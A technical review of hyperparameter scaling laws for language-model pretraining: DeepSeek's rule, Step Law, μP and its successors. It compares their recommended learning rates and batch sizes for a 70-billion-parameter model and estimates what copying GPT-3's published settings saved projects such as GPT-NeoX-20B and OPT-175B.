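Both batch sizes grow mainly with the amount of training text. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends far more on the amount of training text (D) than on the number of parameters (N). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, explain why larger batches help more later in training. Early on, the signal in each update is strong compared with the noise. As the model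 improves, the signal weakens and averaging out the noise becomes more useful.

Developers can raise the batch size during a training run, and Wang and colleagues list GPT-3, PaLM, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and several other large models whose developers did so. In their own tests, with models of up to 1.1 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens, switching to a large batch late in training beat both a constant batch and an early switch. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) also reports better results from changing the batch size than from keeping it constant. A formula that gives one batch size for the whole run therefore describes a simpler recipe than many large developers use.

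Some teams reuse these formulas but choose a batch size well below the result. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) took the critical batch size from Zhang and colleagues' fit, 22.91·D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, then subtracted 20% and rounded down to a power of two. For its longest run, of 152 billion tokens, the formula gives 4.1 million tokens per batch, which the two reductions lower to 2.1 million.

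### DeepSeek's rule and Step Law

DeepSeek published its rule with its first large language model in 2024. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), in a later update, gives it as

- batch size = 0.2920·C^0.3271 tokens,
- learning rate = 0.3118·C^(−0.1250),

fitted on compute budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The Step Law paper prints the second coefficient as 0.3188, a difference of only 2%.

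A reader who gets the definition of C wrong makes a larger error. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, writes it out as

C = (72·n·d² + 12·n·d·s)·D,

where n is the number of layers, d their width and s the length of the text sequences. A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, so the first term is 6ND without the embeddings, and the second adds the cost of attention. The attention term is s/(6d) of the first, or about 8% for a width of 8,192 and sequences of 4,096 tokens. Leaving it out changes the recommended batch by less than 3%. But some later authors describe DeepSeek's C as simply N times D. Without the factor of six, the rule gives a learning rate 25% higher and a batch 44% smaller.

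The Portuguese team used the rule to set a learning rate of 7 × 10^(−4) and a batch size of 2.1 million tokens for a stated budget of 1.47 × 10^22 FLOP. At that budget, the rule gives 5.3 × 10^(−4) and 5.2 million tokens. The team's numbers fit a budget of 1.47 × 10^21 FLOP, so the printed exponent is probably wrong.

Because DeepSeek's rule depends only on C, it recommends the same settings for a small model trained for a long time as for a large one trained briefly. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, separated the two. Their formula, Step Law, is named after StepFun, the Chinese company where most of them worked:

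- learning rate = 1.79·N^(−0.713)·D^0.307,
- batch size = 0.58·D^0.571 tokens.

Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens, using nearly a million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which they estimate cost over $1 million. The dense models had 60 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 100 billion tokens each. For each combination of model size and token count, they tried learning rates from 2^(−10.5) to 2^(−7), raising the exponent by 0.5 each time, and batch sizes from 32,768 to about 4.2 million tokens, doubling each time. All runs used AdamW, with a 2,000-step warm-up and a gradual decay to a final learning rate of 10^(−5). They refitted the formulas on 1,000 random resamples of the results and averaged the coefficients.

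### The formulas at 70 billion parameters

Suppose a rival plans to train a dense model with N = 70 billion on D = 2.4 trillion tokens. Its compute is C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) = 1.008 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's rule gives:

- learning rate = 0.3118 × (1.008 × 10^24)^(−0.125) = 0.3118 × 9.99 × 10^(−4) = 3.1 × 10^(−4),
- batch size = 0.2920 × (1.008 × 10^24)^0.3271 = 0.2920 × 7.10 × 10^7 = 21 million tokens.

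Step Law gives:

- learning rate = 1.79 × (7 × 10^10)^(−0.713) × (2.4 × 10^12)^0.307 = 2.1 × 10^(−4),
- batch size = 0.58 × (2.4 × 10^12)^0.571 = 0.58 × 1.17 × 10^7 = 6.8 million tokens.

Porian and colleagues' study of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws also produced formulas for both settings, which depend on N alone. With those and Ajroldi and colleagues' formulas, a rival has at least four recommendations to choose from:

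| Formula | Learning rate | Tokens per batch | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.1 × 10^(−4) | 21 million | 116,000 |
| Step Law | 2.1 × 10^(−4) | 6.8 million | 353,000 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 1.3 × 10^(−4) | 7.5 million | 320,000 |
| Porian and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^(−4) | 32 million | 75,000 |

Ajroldi and colleagues measure batch size in sequences, so the table assumes 4,096 tokens per sequence. Zhang and colleagues' fit gives a critical batch size of about 15 million tokens for a run of 2.4 trillion tokens. Two of the formulas therefore recommend a batch above the critical size, and the other two recommend about half that size.

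The learning rates differ partly because the batch sizes do. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the best learning rate for Adam-type optimizers grows roughly with the square root of the batch size, as long as the batch is small compared with the noise. DeepSeek's batch is three times the size of Step Law's, which would justify a learning rate about 1.75 times as high. DeepSeek's learning rate is 1.5 times as high.

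All four recommendations are long extrapolations. The largest model used to fit Step Law is 70 times smaller than this one, and the largest compute budget used to fit DeepSeek's rule is over 3,000 times smaller than this model's. However, DeepSeek used its rule for a model with 67 billion parameters. Nobody has published a full grid search at this scale that would show which recommendation is best.

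### How much a wrong setting costs

Li and colleagues compared several formulas at their test point of a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.094% above the lowest they found, compared with 0.371% for Porian and colleagues' settings and 0.926% for DeepSeek's.

As with errors in model size, making up such small differences in loss can take a lot of compute. A rough estimate of the extra compute requires assuming that Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted Chinchilla formula describes these models, and that a badly tuned run performs like a well-tuned run trained on fewer tokens.

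1. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.36 at the test point, of which 0.197 comes from the limited amount of data.
2. DeepSeek's settings add 0.926% of 2.36, or 0.022.
3. A well-tuned run would have a data term of 0.197 + 0.022 = 0.219 if it used (0.219/0.197)^(−1/0.3658) = 0.75 of the tokens.

By this estimate, DeepSeek's settings wasted about 25% of the compute and Step Law's about 3%. If the well-tuned run could also use a smaller model, the figures would be about 20% and 2%.

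The same percentage increase in loss wastes a larger share of the budget at larger scales, because more of the remaining loss is irreducible. For the model with 70 billion parameters, a loss 0.926% above the best possible would waste about half of the budget, and even 0.094% would waste about 8%.

But DeepSeek's error at the test point may not carry over to the larger model. At the test point, DeepSeek's learning rate is half of Step Law's, even though its batch is 1.7 times as large. At 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek's learning rate is higher than Step Law's, and the two recommendations are much closer after allowing for batch size.

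The comparison also favoured Step Law because Li and colleagues tested every formula with their own schedule, which ends at a fixed learning rate. Many developers instead lower the rate to a tenth of its peak, so a higher peak also means a higher final rate. Li and colleagues found that the best peak for a billion-parameter model was lower with that kind of schedule than with theirs. They think this is why most older formulas gave learning rates that were too low in their test. Some of the 25% therefore comes from using learning rates with a schedule they weren't fitted for.

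Errors matter much less near the optimum. Li and colleagues describe a plateau around the best settings, and Schaipp measured its width for batch size. In two large public collections of runs, including Step Law's, he found a range of batch sizes that wasted at most 5% of the compute, with the largest about four times the smallest. His curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so a batch can be anywhere from half to double the best size. If 6.8 million tokens were best for the model with 70 billion parameters, anything from 3.4 million to about 14 million would stay within the 5% limit. DeepSeek's 21 million is outside that range, and the curve suggests it would waste roughly 12%. These estimates assume that the rival adjusts the learning rate to suit the batch, and that the plateau is as wide at 70 billion parameters as in models with a billion or fewer.

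Twelve percent of this budget is about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Li and colleagues needed for the 120 runs at their test point. A rival training at this scale would therefore have good reason to run some tests of its own before trusting any of the four formulas.

### Tests of Step Law and its rivals in 2026

Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tried the formula on models far below its original range. They trained 935 small models on simple children's stories, and based their main fit on models with about 0.25 million to 2 million parameters. Step Law's learning rate was too high in every case, typically by a factor of four. The best settings still followed power laws, but with different numbers:

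- learning rate = 0.0985·N^(−0.508)·D^0.238,
- batch size = 0.00036·D^0.931 tokens.

Model size may not be the only cause of the gap. At 59 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, near the bottom of Step Law's range, the new formula still gives a learning rate half that of Step Law. The experiment also used different data, a much smaller vocabulary and a shorter warm-up, and the researchers ran each setting only once. Their batch formula explains 95% of the variation in their results but extrapolates badly. For 2.4 trillion tokens, it recommends a batch of about 120 million.

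In a second test, *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best learning rate curved upwards on logarithmic scales as runs grew, so a straight line fitted to small runs predicted too low a value for large ones. The team trained models with 22 million to 707 million parameters on 5 billion to 100 billion tokens, with a fixed batch size. When they used runs of 5 billion and 8 billion tokens to predict the best learning rate for their largest model at 100 billion tokens, the prediction was roughly half the best value. Making up for the error would have taken 17% more compute. With longer test runs, the error shrank and the extra compute fell to about 1%.

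They trace the bend to the size of the model's weights. Learning depends on how far each update turns the weights relative to their size, which they call the effective learning rate. AdamW includes weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and over time their size settles at a level that depends on the learning rate. At low learning rates, settling can take hundreds of thousands of steps, so the relation between the nominal and the effective rate changes during the run. The effective rate followed a much straighter line, and extrapolating it from the same short runs led to only 1.2% extra compute.

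This method takes a lot of compute, though. The short runs used the full-size model, and together they took 13% of the compute of a complete learning-rate sweep at the target size. If the sweep covers nine or ten learning rates, that is more than one final run. Using smaller models instead also worked fairly well, with 2.2% extra compute, but the tests took 21% of the compute of the full sweep. A rival with only enough compute for one large run could not use either method.

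Schaipp found a way to get more out of each sweep. He modelled the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + P/M^p + Q/K^q,

where M is the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps, so that D = MK. The third term shrinks with larger batches and the fourth with more steps. For a fixed D, the best batch size grows as D^(q/(p+q)) and doesn't depend on N. A direct fit uses only the best run from each batch-size sweep, whereas this formula also learns from the others. Schaipp fitted both kinds to Step Law's runs, leaving out the longest runs for each model size:

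| Fit to Step Law's runs | Best batch size | At 2.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Published Step Law | 0.58·D^0.571 | 6.8 million |
| Direct, all batch sizes | 6.29·D^0.468 | 3.9 million |
| Direct, two batch sizes per sweep | 2,853·D^0.210 | 1.1 million |
| Three-term, all batch sizes | 0.667·D^0.566 | 6.8 million |
| Three-term, two batch sizes per sweep | 0.84·D^0.555 | 6.2 million |

Fitting the three-term law to 28% of the runs was enough to recover almost the same formula. The published coefficients are therefore less valuable to a rival, which can find its own with about a quarter of the effort, though it still has to find the best learning rate for every batch size it tries. The three-term law is also a poor tool for forecasters, because fitting it to Step Law's runs gave an irreducible loss, E, of about zero, which can't be right for human language.

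### What a rival can reuse

The most reusable finding is that batch size should scale with the amount of data. Romanyukov and colleagues, like Step Law, found that model size had no effect on the best batch size, though their coefficients were very different from Step Law's. Ajroldi and colleagues found a weak effect, with an exponent of 0.145 for model size compared with 0.46 for the amount of data.

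How fast the batch size should grow is less certain. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives an exponent of 0.5 for growth with training tokens, within the published range of 0.33 to 0.82. The low end is misleading because it is DeepSeek's exponent of 0.3271, which is for growth with compute. Schaipp converts it to 0.688 for tokens, which is above Step Law's 0.571.

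The learning-rate exponents for model size vary just as much, from −0.36 in Porian and colleagues' formula to −0.713 in Step Law. If a model grows from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters with the same data, the learning rate falls by a factor of 21 under Step Law but only 6 under Ajroldi and colleagues' formula.

Hardware often dictates the batch size, and a rival that can't choose it freely should be careful with any of these formulas. Ajroldi and colleagues found that with a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls as the token count grows. If the batch size can grow too, the best learning rate rises. For four times as many tokens, Step Law raises the learning rate by 53%, while theory for a fixed batch size implies halving it. A rival that copies the learning rate without the batch size can therefore change its learning rate in the wrong direction.

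Changes to the data or the model's shape seem to do less harm. Li and colleagues tested Step Law on a mix of English and Chinese and on two mixes with much more code, and its settings gave a loss within 0.25% of the lowest. On mixture-of-experts models, the gap was within 0.5%. In another of their tests, the best learning rate for models with about 400 million parameters but different depths and widths ranged from 6.9 × 10^(−4) to 1.95 × 10^(−3), so even a perfect formula based only on N and D would miss some of this variation.

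The formulas are also specific to AdamW. Many developers now use Muon, a newer optimizer, for part or all of their training, and Schaipp notes that it allows larger batches. The Portuguese team took its AdamW learning rate from DeepSeek's rule, but its listed rate for Muon is ten times as high. Yandex ran its own scaling experiments for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model trained with Muon. At the learning rate those experiments predicted, the experts' outputs grew unstably, and Yandex had to add a penalty to the training objective to limit their growth.

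A rival that starts from an open model and continues its training needs another fit. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, measure the existing model's loss on the new data, calculate how much compute a model trained from scratch would need to reach it, and add the planned budget. They use the total in formulas fitted to models with 100 million and 500 million parameters, and claim that this reduces the searching needed by 70–90%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the predicted learning rate of 5 × 10^(−5) gave an average benchmark score of 51.3. A rate of 3 × 10^(−5) gave 51.0, and a rate ten times the predicted value gave 47.6. The formula was most useful for avoiding a large mistake, because a rough guess near the right value would have done almost as well.

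## Learning-rate transfer rules derived from theory

The fitted formulas predict how the best learning rate changes as a model grows. Another approach is to set the model up so that the best learning rate hardly changes, which lets a developer tune a small proxy model and copy its settings to the large one. The best-known rules for doing this are called maximal update parametrization, or μP. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned them into a tuning method for language models. Nearly all the evidence comes from open research, but one of the 2026 tests is a company's own training run for a model with 155 billion parameters.

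### Why wider models need lower learning rates

The width n of a transformer is the number of values it uses to represent each token. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds the results. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Standard initialization compensates by making the variance of the weights proportional to 1/n, which keeps the unit's output about the same size at every width.

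Training upsets this balance. Adam and its variants move each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, regardless of the gradient's size. These movements push the output in the same direction, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and one step changes the output by an amount proportional to n·η, where n is the width. Doubling the width at the same learning rate therefore doubles the change in the output, so the best learning rate falls.

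Lowering the rate for the whole model doesn't solve the problem, because a rate low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide model leaves the embeddings almost untrained. The embedding layer looks up a stored vector for each token without summing over n terms, so a step moves its values by about η at any width.

μP therefore treats each type of layer separately. For a model m times as wide as the proxy, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, give these rules for Adam-type optimizers:

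| Layer | Initialization variance | Learning rate | Output multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | unchanged | unchanged | none |
| Hidden | divide by m | divide by m | none |
| Output | unchanged | unchanged | 1/m |

*Tensor Programs V* leaves out the multiplier and instead divides the output layer's variance by m² and its learning rate by m. With Adam, the two versions have the same effect. μP also divides attention scores by the size of each attention head, whereas standard models divide by its square root.

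### Widening a model eightfold

Suppose a proxy model has a width of 512, a best learning rate of 0.001 and an initialization variance of 0.0016 in every layer. The target model has a width of 4,096, so the width ratio m is 8.

- The embedding layer keeps its learning rate of 0.001 and its variance of 0.0016.
- The hidden layers get a learning rate of 0.001/8 = 0.000125 and a variance of 0.0016/8 = 0.0002.
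- The output layer keeps both numbers, and the model multiplies its results by 1/8.

If the inputs have a typical size of 1, a hidden unit's output starts with a standard deviation of √(512 × 0.0016) = 0.91 in the proxy and √(4,096 × 0.0002) = 0.91 in the target. If all the weight changes shift that output in the same direction, one step changes it by 512 × 0.001 = 0.51 in the proxy. In the target, one step would change it by 4.1 at the old learning rate and 0.51 at the new one. The output layer also changes by 4,096 × 0.001/8 = 0.51 per step, although its starting values are smaller than the proxy's by a factor of √8.

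Equal step sizes don't guarantee that the best learning rate stays the same. The proxy has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but the loss must still improve with width, or there would be no point in training the larger model. *Tensor Programs V* found that such proxies exist but left the reason open. The derivation also assumes a fixed dataset, few training steps compared with the width, and weight changes that line up fully with the inputs. Real training runs break all three assumptions, as Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) point out in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, so the case for μP depends on experiments.

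### The original tests

The cleanest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a small German-to-English translation model with 40 million parameters. The researchers compared 5 trials at full size with 64 trials on a proxy with 4 million parameters, which took the same compute, and repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 without it. The gap was wider at the 25th percentile, where the scores were 35.27 and 33.62. Copying settings from a small model without μP made training diverge.

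The two larger tests compared tuned models with published ones:

| Target model | Proxy | Tuning cost, as a share of one full run | Loss with μP | Loss of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million | about 100% | 1.683 | 1.731 |
| GPT-3 style, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million | 7% | 1.98 | 2.03 |

For BERT-large, an older Google model that fills in missing words, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on the proxy. Each trial took about 1/220 of the compute of the full run, so the whole search used about as much compute as 1.16 full runs. Using settings from the same search for BERT-base, a smaller model in the family, lowered its loss from 1.995 to 1.970.

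It is plausible that tuning the GPT-3-style μP model took 7% as much compute as training it. The proxy was 168 times smaller, so that 7% is enough for about 12 proxy runs on the full amount of text, or for many more short ones. But the improvement in loss can't all be due to better settings. The researchers retrained the original model as a baseline and mistakenly gave it a different attention design from the μP model. They also had to train the μP model at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging. The μP model scored about as well overall as a GPT-3 model twice its size, although it did worse than the baseline on one of the few-shot tests.

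Models and training methods have changed a lot since 2022. Later work has mostly confirmed that the best learning rate carries over from narrow models to wide ones, but has found problems with transfer across almost everything else that a developer changes when scaling up.

### Most of the benefit comes from one layer

Kalra and Barkeshli measured transfer in three ways: how well a simple formula fits the losses at different widths and learning rates, how much loss the chosen setup costs at very large width, and whether errors in the learning rate do more or less harm as models widen. For the third measure, suppose that:

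- the improvement still to come from widening shrinks as n^(−α),
- the gap between the best learning rate at width n and its final value shrinks as n^(−β) on a logarithmic scale,
- the curvature of the loss around the best learning rate changes as n^γ.

The harm from a wrong learning rate is proportional to the curvature times the square of the error, which scales as n^(γ−2β), where n is model width. Relative to the remaining improvement, this harm scales as n^κ, where κ = α − 2β + γ. A negative κ means errors matter less in wider models. For μP, the measured κ was −2.64.

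Kalra and Barkeshli compared μP with a standard setup that already divided the learning rate by the width in every layer. This setup also had a negative κ, but its training was unstable and the formula's error was about three times as large. μP differed from it in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations. Restoring the embedding layer's higher learning rate alone was enough to match μP on all three measures. When they lowered the embedding layer's learning rate partway through a μP run, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

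If this result holds, a rival could get most of the benefit of μP just by dividing the learning rate by the width everywhere except in the embeddings. The tests used models of up to about a billion parameters, one dataset and one run per setting. Changing only the attention scaling made transfer fragile in both setups, so the parts of μP interact in ways that nobody has fully explained.

### Depth, batch size and training length

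μP was derived for changes in width, but developers usually make their models deeper too. *Tensor Programs V* reported that most settings also carried over to deeper models, with some exceptions. Dey and colleagues tested this on models with 2 to 128 layers and found that under μP the best learning rate shifted with depth. A transformer adds the output of each block of layers to a running total, so their fix, CompleteP, multiplies each block's output by 1/m_L, where m_L is how many times deeper the model is than the proxy. For models with 1.9 billion parameters, it saved 11.8% of the compute compared with μP at the best shape, and 34.4% with 179 layers.

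Researchers still disagree about the exact rule for depth. Apple's *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) found that dividing by √m_L worked as well, which contradicts Dey and colleagues. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) instead scales the learning rate as depth to the power −3/2. In small image-classification tests, that rule cut the typical error in the learning rate from a factor of about 2.1 to 1.14.

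The Apple team also found that the best learning rate needs a correction when the batch size changes or the run gets longer. Its rule multiplies the learning rate by √(m_B/m_D), where m_B and m_D are the factors by which the batch size and the number of training tokens grow. If both grow by the same factor, the learning rate stays the same. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reported a different result for models that combine attention with state-space layers. Cutting the batch from 64 to 8, with the same number of steps, lowered the best learning rate by a factor of two to three. The Apple rule predicts no change, because training tokens also fell eightfold. The shift was the same at both widths tested, so a developer could still retune on the narrow model.

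The Apple rule also conflicts with Step Law. If a developer quadruples the training tokens and raises the batch size as Step Law recommends, the Apple rule lowers the learning rate by 26%, while Step Law raises it by 53%. The two groups used different schedules and datasets, and nobody has compared the rules directly over long runs.

Tuning on a small proxy model also makes more detailed searches possible. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for 13 types of component in a model with 50 million parameters, a search that would take far too much compute at full size. A model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. When they moved both sets of settings to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with about 420 times the compute, the advantage shrank to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.3. The procedure therefore made the larger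 training run more efficient as well as saving compute on the search. The experiments used a single dataset and learning-rate schedule, and the gain may keep shrinking in larger models.

### Conflicting rules for weight decay

*Tensor Programs V* listed weight decay among the settings that do not transfer. In the usual version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. When μP divides η by eight, it also makes the decay eight times weaker. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that this spoils transfer in longer runs. With models of up to a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the best learning rate carried over well only when the decay strength did not depend on the learning rate. A developer can get the same effect by multiplying λ by eight in the hidden layers.

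That correction assumes a fixed amount of training data. Kalra and Barkeshli found that when tokens grew in proportion to parameters, adding weight decay pushed κ up to about zero, so errors in the learning rate no longer became less harmful as width increased. Scaling weight decay differently reduced the drift but did not remove it.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* lists three published rules for combining weight decay with μP and the Muon optimizer, and adds a fitted rule of its own. Making a model eight times wider at the same depth gives it about 64 times as many parameters, and the four rules then recommend very different changes to λ:

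| Rule for λ | Same amount of data | 64 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/data | unchanged | divide by 64 |
| Proportional to 1/√(data × parameters) | divide by 8 | divide by 64 |
| Proportional to 1/width | divide by 8 | divide by 8 |
| Fitted, data^(−0.870) × parameters^0.398 | multiply by 5.2 | divide by 7 |

The fitted rule comes from models with at most 398 million parameters that were trained on the same text many times, a setting in which weight decay matters more than usual. It beat the theoretical rules in the researchers' largest extrapolation test, even though they chose a test case that should have favoured those rules. But the full set of grid searches behind the fitted rule covered 110 combinations of model size, data and number of passes, while a transfer rule needs only one tuned proxy model.

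### Transfer and fitting on mixture-of-experts models

In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the fitted and transfer approaches on mixture-of-experts models. For the fitted approach, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each and derived a formula that sets one learning rate for the whole model. For the transfer approach, they tuned a proxy with 2 billion parameters under μP, with added corrections for depth, weight decay and training length. They then used each approach to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

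The fitted learning rate gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage on higher-quality data, the smaller model scored 43.5% on the MMLU exam questions with the fitted rate and 42.2% with the transferred rate. On a Chinese equivalent, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%. The advantage is modest. The transfer method combined several rules, and a mistake in any of them could have caused its worse results. The researchers did not test dense models.

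Zhou and colleagues argue that newer architectures have less need for μP. Many models now include QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares. In their standard models, QK-Norm kept attention scores from blowing up as width grew, and the problem returned when they removed it. They also tuned separate learning rates for four parts of the model, including the embeddings, and gained almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result, or with the Apple team's gains from tuning components separately. The three groups used different architectures, and no published experiment has established which difference matters.

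Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, combined the two approaches to train a model at the Korean company Kakao. It has 155 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion for each token. They worked in two steps:

1. They used a version of μP to carry the learning rate across widths. In short tests with Muon, the best rate stayed the same from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion total parameters, even though the number of experts also increased.
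2. They trained a proxy with 10.8 billion parameters five times, with different learning rates, and estimated the best rate at intervals between 255 billion and 502 billion tokens. A straight line on logarithmic scales then gave a rate of 3.85 × 10^(−4) for 10 trillion tokens.

Kim and colleagues report that the final run used about 98 times as much compute as the five proxy runs combined, which would put the search at 1% of the final run's compute. But their model sizes and token counts imply a ratio of only about 20, and 98 is close to the ratio for a single proxy run. The search therefore probably used about 5% as much compute as the final run, similar to the 7% in *Tensor Programs V*. Kim and colleagues estimate that also searching across model sizes, as a fitted formula such as Step Law requires, would have taken another 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly a fifth of the final run's compute.

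The final run was stable and the model scored well for its compute, so the learning rate was at least adequate. Kim and colleagues lacked the budget to try others at full size, so it is unknown whether this one was the best. The second step also extrapolates a long way, from data that span a factor of two in tokens to a run 20 times longer. The method does not cover batch size, which Kim and colleagues chose to suit the hardware.

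### A procedure instead of a number

A rival can use a transfer rule to find settings that suit its own data and tokenizer, rather than copying the publisher's. It has to run the search itself, but if the Kakao and GPT-3 examples are typical, the search takes 5–7% as much compute as the final run.

A procedure for setting learning rates also stays useful longer than a fitted coefficient. Researchers have adapted μP from dense models and Adam to mixtures of experts and Muon without changing its basic argument about sums over n terms, whereas formulas such as Step Law are specific to AdamW. The rules still need some revision for each new design, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that some designs may need them less.

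Using the procedure also takes some skill. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that a mistake in one of CompleteP's rules for the embedding layer made their checks fail, and Dey and colleagues later corrected their table and released code. *Tensor Programs V* describes a test for such errors that takes little compute. With the same settings, a wider model should do at least as well as a narrower one throughout training, so a developer can catch many mistakes early in a run.

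Nobody can withdraw the procedure now. The rules for width fit in a three-row table, Microsoft released software for applying them in 2022, and a competent researcher could rederive the main one from the argument about sums. If developers stopped publishing, a rival could still tune a small model and transfer its learning rate to a wider one. The rival would lose access to future findings on training length and weight decay, where researchers have not agreed on a rule derived from theory and developers still rely on empirical fits.

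## What past replication projects saved by using published settings

Some developers have skipped most of the search for training settings by copying another company's. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020 listed the shape, learning rate and batch size of eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI kept the weights, training code and dataset private. By mid-2022, three groups had trained large models with help from those settings: EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective; Meta; and BigScience, an open academic collaboration that used a French public supercomputer. All three wrote openly about what went wrong, and their records are the best evidence of how much published settings help in practice, though only for dense models of that period.

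### How Cottier estimated the savings

In 2022, Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3-like models spread for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He estimated the compute that OpenAI's published settings saved in three steps:

1. He started with his own guess that a developer spends 35% of a project's compute on finding hyperparameters, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. A researcher who had trained large models in industry told him it was perhaps 10%, and certainly between 1% and 30%. Cottier gave the researcher's view three times the weight of his own, so (3 × 10% + 35%)/4 = 16%, with an interval of 3% to 40%.
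2. Without OpenAI's table, a rival could have started from the settings of similar models, though these would have fitted less well. Cottier therefore halved the estimate to 8%, with an interval of 1% to 20%.
3. He put the total compute cost of OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, at $6 million. Combining the two ranges in a simulation gave a saving of $440,000, with an interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

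The 8% is therefore based on one expert's rough range, Cottier's intuition and a round factor of two. The dollar figure may be somewhat high. According to Meta's logbook, as reported in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the final run took 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Meta's team estimated that experiments roughly doubled the project's carbon footprint. If the experiments also doubled its cost, the total was about $4 million, 8% of which is $320,000.

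Cottier also estimated how much time different disclosures saved, or would have saved if OpenAI had made them:

| Disclosure | Project | Time saved | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (published) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Dataset and processing code (withheld) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Training code (withheld) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
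| Training code (withheld) | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |

EleutherAI's volunteers worked on their training code, mostly part-time, from December 2020 until they released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. This is the main reason for the two-month estimate. Meta had more experienced engineers, so Cottier thought public code would have helped it less. He noted that removing duplicates from the dataset had taken EleutherAI several days, and guessed that preparing the whole dataset took at least ten times as long.

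The hyperparameters therefore saved EleutherAI less time than the code or the data would have, though the intervals overlap. Cottier did not separately estimate the value of knowing GPT-3's architecture. He still thought that implementation details (architecture and hyperparameters) had done more to spread GPT-3-like models than code or data, partly because developers published these details early but released code and data late or never.

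A rival in 2026 differs from these teams in ways that both raise and lower the estimate. It can choose from several public formulas for learning rate and batch size, so losing any one of them would set it back less than Cottier's halving implies. But it may be building a mixture of experts with a new optimizer and a long stage of reinforcement learning, and GPT-3's table covers none of these.

### GPT-NeoX-20B

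EleutherAI could not afford to test different settings on a model with 20 billion parameters, so it interpolated between GPT-3's learning rates of 1.0 × 10^(−4) for 13 billion parameters and 0.6 × 10^(−4) for 175 billion (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*). The paper gives the result as 0.97 × 10^(−5), which is lower than both and almost certainly a misprint for 0.97 × 10^(−4). A rival that copied the printed number would have trained with a tenth of the intended learning rate.

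The team also copied the batch size of OpenAI's largest model, about 3.15 million tokens, because that size used the hardware well. It chose the weight decay from its own small experiments. At the reported speed on 96 GPUs, the training run would have taken about 58 days, so the two weeks in Cottier's estimate would have been about a quarter of the training time.

Copying published settings was quick, but Black and colleagues had changed the architecture, data and tokenizer. They wrote that their hyperparameters were almost certainly no longer optimal, "and potentially never were". They also found a coding mistake in the normalization layers when it was too late to restart, although small tests later suggested it did no harm. The finished model beat a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on 22 of 32 tests and did worse on four, so the borrowed settings were at least usable.

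### OPT-175B

Meta aimed to match GPT-3 in size and performance. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that Meta's settings "largely follow" OpenAI's, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, Meta used the same learning rates as GPT-3. For the largest model, however, Meta's table lists a peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10^(−4), twice OpenAI's value, and a batch of 2 million tokens instead of 3.2 million.

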